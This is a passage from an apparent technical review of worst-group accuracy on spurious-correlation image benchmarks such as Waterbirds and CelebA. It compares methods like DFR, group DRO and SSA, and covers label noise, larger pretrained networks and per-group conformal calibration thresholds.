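Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on both waterbird groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 89.3%. This bias is small with four groups but grows with the number of groups.

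### Errors in the labels

When Jo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled species in Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose by 3.5 points and its average accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.7%. The worst-group gain amounts to more than a third of the method's measured errors on that group, though training on cleaner labels may account for some of it. The gain is also larger than the difference in worst-group accuracy between SSA with 60 group labels and group DRO with 5,994.

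As classifiers improve, wrong labels make up a growing share of the remaining errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 10,980 images from other vision benchmarks. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

The species labels in the collection that supplied the birds contain errors too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used a corrected version and dropped 252 images whose true species was not among the collection's 200. Many such errors don't affect the class labels in Waterbirds, since confusing two species of gull leaves the class unchanged. Some background labels are also doubtful. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* describes "water" scenes dominated by vegetation or sand, and suggests that these images may explain why its inferred groups gave better results than the official ones.

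Random errors in the training set's class labels do much more damage. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting* weights each training image by how well its features match those of labelled validation images from the minority groups. It needs group labels for validation but only one round of ERM training. When 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were flipped, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.4%, while group DRO's fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. Group DRO probably loses more because flipping 10% of the 3,498 landbirds on land creates about 350 false "waterbirds on land", compared with about 50 correctly labelled ones. If the groups are based on the flipped labels, group DRO concentrates on a group in which about 87% of the images are mislabelled.

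### What group labels add to the same method

Comparing one method with and without group labels isolates the labels' value better than comparing different methods. To and colleagues made this comparison for *diverse prototypical ensembles*, which replace the final layer of a trained network with 15 reference points, or prototypes, per class. Images close to a class's prototypes get a high score for that class. A penalty pushes each class's prototypes apart so they can represent different kinds of image, such as waterbirds on water and on land. To and colleagues trained the prototypes on validation images, balancing the groups when they had group labels and the classes when they didn't. The DFR figures below use the setup from *Change is Hard*.

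| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, group labels | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 89.0% | 89.0% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Prototypes, standard network | 91.0% | 91.0% | 81.9% | 87.7% |
| Prototypes, longer training | 94.1% | 94.1% | 84.6% | 90.3% |

The group labels add nothing on Waterbirds, whose validation set is already balanced, but they add 6 to 13 points on CelebA. DFR gains more, so the labels help less when a method already works well without them. Even the results that To and colleagues report "without" group labels may have used some, because they describe choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set.

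### More groups

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to test whether the methods rank in the same order on harder datasets. For every method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best three by worst-group validation accuracy, and repeated each with three random seeds. UrbanCars has more than one spurious cue. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, with different backgrounds as cues. SpuCoSun has four classes of scene, with generated objects such as fruit or sports equipment as cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the number of groups in brackets.

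| Method | Waterbirds (4) | CelebA (4) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| SSA | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Equal group sampling | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
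| Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, ranks first on Waterbirds but seventh of nine methods on SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun (the table omits two of the nine). DFR and equal group sampling perform more consistently across datasets. Equal sampling beats group DRO on every dataset except CelebA, and Joshi and colleagues suspect that frequent changes in the group weights make group DRO harder to train. SSA, which needs group labels only on the validation set, comes within 1.2 points of equal sampling on SpuCoSun with 1,612 labels. Equal sampling also needs group labels on at least 28,000 training images.

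No method closes the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the harder datasets. Averaged over the eight methods other than ERM, the gap is 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA, but 13 on both eight-group datasets and 15 on SpuCoSun. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the size of their minority groups, so the number of groups may not be the only cause. Settings also matter more on the harder datasets. On UrbanCars, the careful search raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 23 points over earlier results for the same methods.

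In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) varied the number of groups within the same collection of images. They repainted photographs of 20 classes in 20 artistic styles, then chose $K$ classes and $K$ styles to form $K^2$ groups. Each class keeps all its images in one dominant style and a share $\mu$ of its images in every other style. With 144 groups, no method that trains without group labels clearly beat ERM on any of eight datasets. Among methods that use group labels, group subsampling often did best.

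They conclude that diversity itself reduces bias, but their design also weakens the correlation as groups are added. The dominant style's share of a class is

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\mu}.$$

At $\mu = 10\%$, this is 91% with two styles and 48% with 12, so ERM has less reason to rely on style.

Worst-group accuracy is also hard to measure across 144 groups. If a classifier is right on 80% of every group and each group has 30 test images, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 60% by chance. Mussard and colleagues therefore choose settings by the average of the three worst groups. When $K$ was four or more, this gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set than choosing by the single worst group.

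### Larger pretrained networks

In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) used five training methods to fit new final layers to four frozen networks. Two of the networks had learned without class labels, CLIP from captions and DINOv2 from images alone. The table shows the most accurate method for each network.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
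|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DFR, 81.2% | DFR, 85.1% |
| CLIP | DFR, 83.8% | last-layer group DRO, 90.5% |
| DINOv2 | DFR, 94.9% | last-layer group DRO, 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFR, 87.7% | last-layer group DRO, 87.4% |

DFR stays in first place on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Switching from ResNet-50 to DINOv2, with no extra group labels, improves DFR by almost 14 points on Waterbirds, which is more than most differences between methods. But DINOv2 does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on CelebA. The ResNet-50 results are lower than those in other papers because the network's initial training was deliberately simple.

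### Spending the labels on calibration

Octadion and colleagues also tested a different use for group labels. In *conformal prediction*, a classifier returns a set of classes that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. Let $s(x,y)$ be a score that is high when the classifier thinks class $y$ fits image $x$ badly. Using labelled calibration images, the developer finds the threshold $\hat q$ that 90% of the correct classes' scores stay below. For a new image, the classifier returns

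$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}.$$

*Coverage* is the share of images whose prediction set contains the correct class. A single threshold controls only overall coverage. In one test, an ordinary model covered 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration images, so its low coverage barely affected overall coverage.

The remedy is a separate threshold for each group. The classifier includes class $c$ if $s(x,c) \le \hat q_{(c,a)}$, where $a$ is the image's background. This requires no retraining, but it does require group labels for the calibration data and knowing the background of every new image. The table gives worst-group coverage on Waterbirds for the same ERM classifiers.

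| Network | One threshold | A threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4% | 87.0% |
| CLIP | 50.9% | 85.4% |
| DINOv2 | 81.8% | 88.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.7% | 86.5% |

Across both datasets, changing the training method shifted worst-group coverage by up to 36 points with a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds. Octadion and colleagues note that separate thresholds bring coverage close to the target by construction, so the useful finding is how far coverage can miss the target with a single threshold.

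Coverage can rise without any gain in accuracy, because with two classes a set containing both is always correct but doesn't identify the bird. For CLIP, separate thresholds increased the worst group's average set size from 1.08 classes to 1.28, so at least 28% of these images received both classes. The larger sets reflect the classifier's uncertainty better, but they don't improve its recognition of waterbirds on land, which still takes better training or a better network. Retraining the whole ResNet-50 with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 73.8%, while coverage under separate thresholds hardly changed. With separate thresholds, robust training also tended to make the worst group's sets smaller.

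Calibration can also run short of minority images. Setting a threshold for 90% coverage in a group takes at least nine images from that group. With the 133 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds validation set, actual coverage would vary by about 2.5 points between calibration samples. It would vary by about 6 points with 14 images, the number expected if the validation set had the training set's group proportions.

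If the background of new images is unknown, a second classifier can predict it. In 30 of 34 tests, coverage with these predictions was within two points of coverage with the true groups. But Octadion and colleagues trained that classifier with the training set's attribute labels, which most of the other methods are designed to avoid using.
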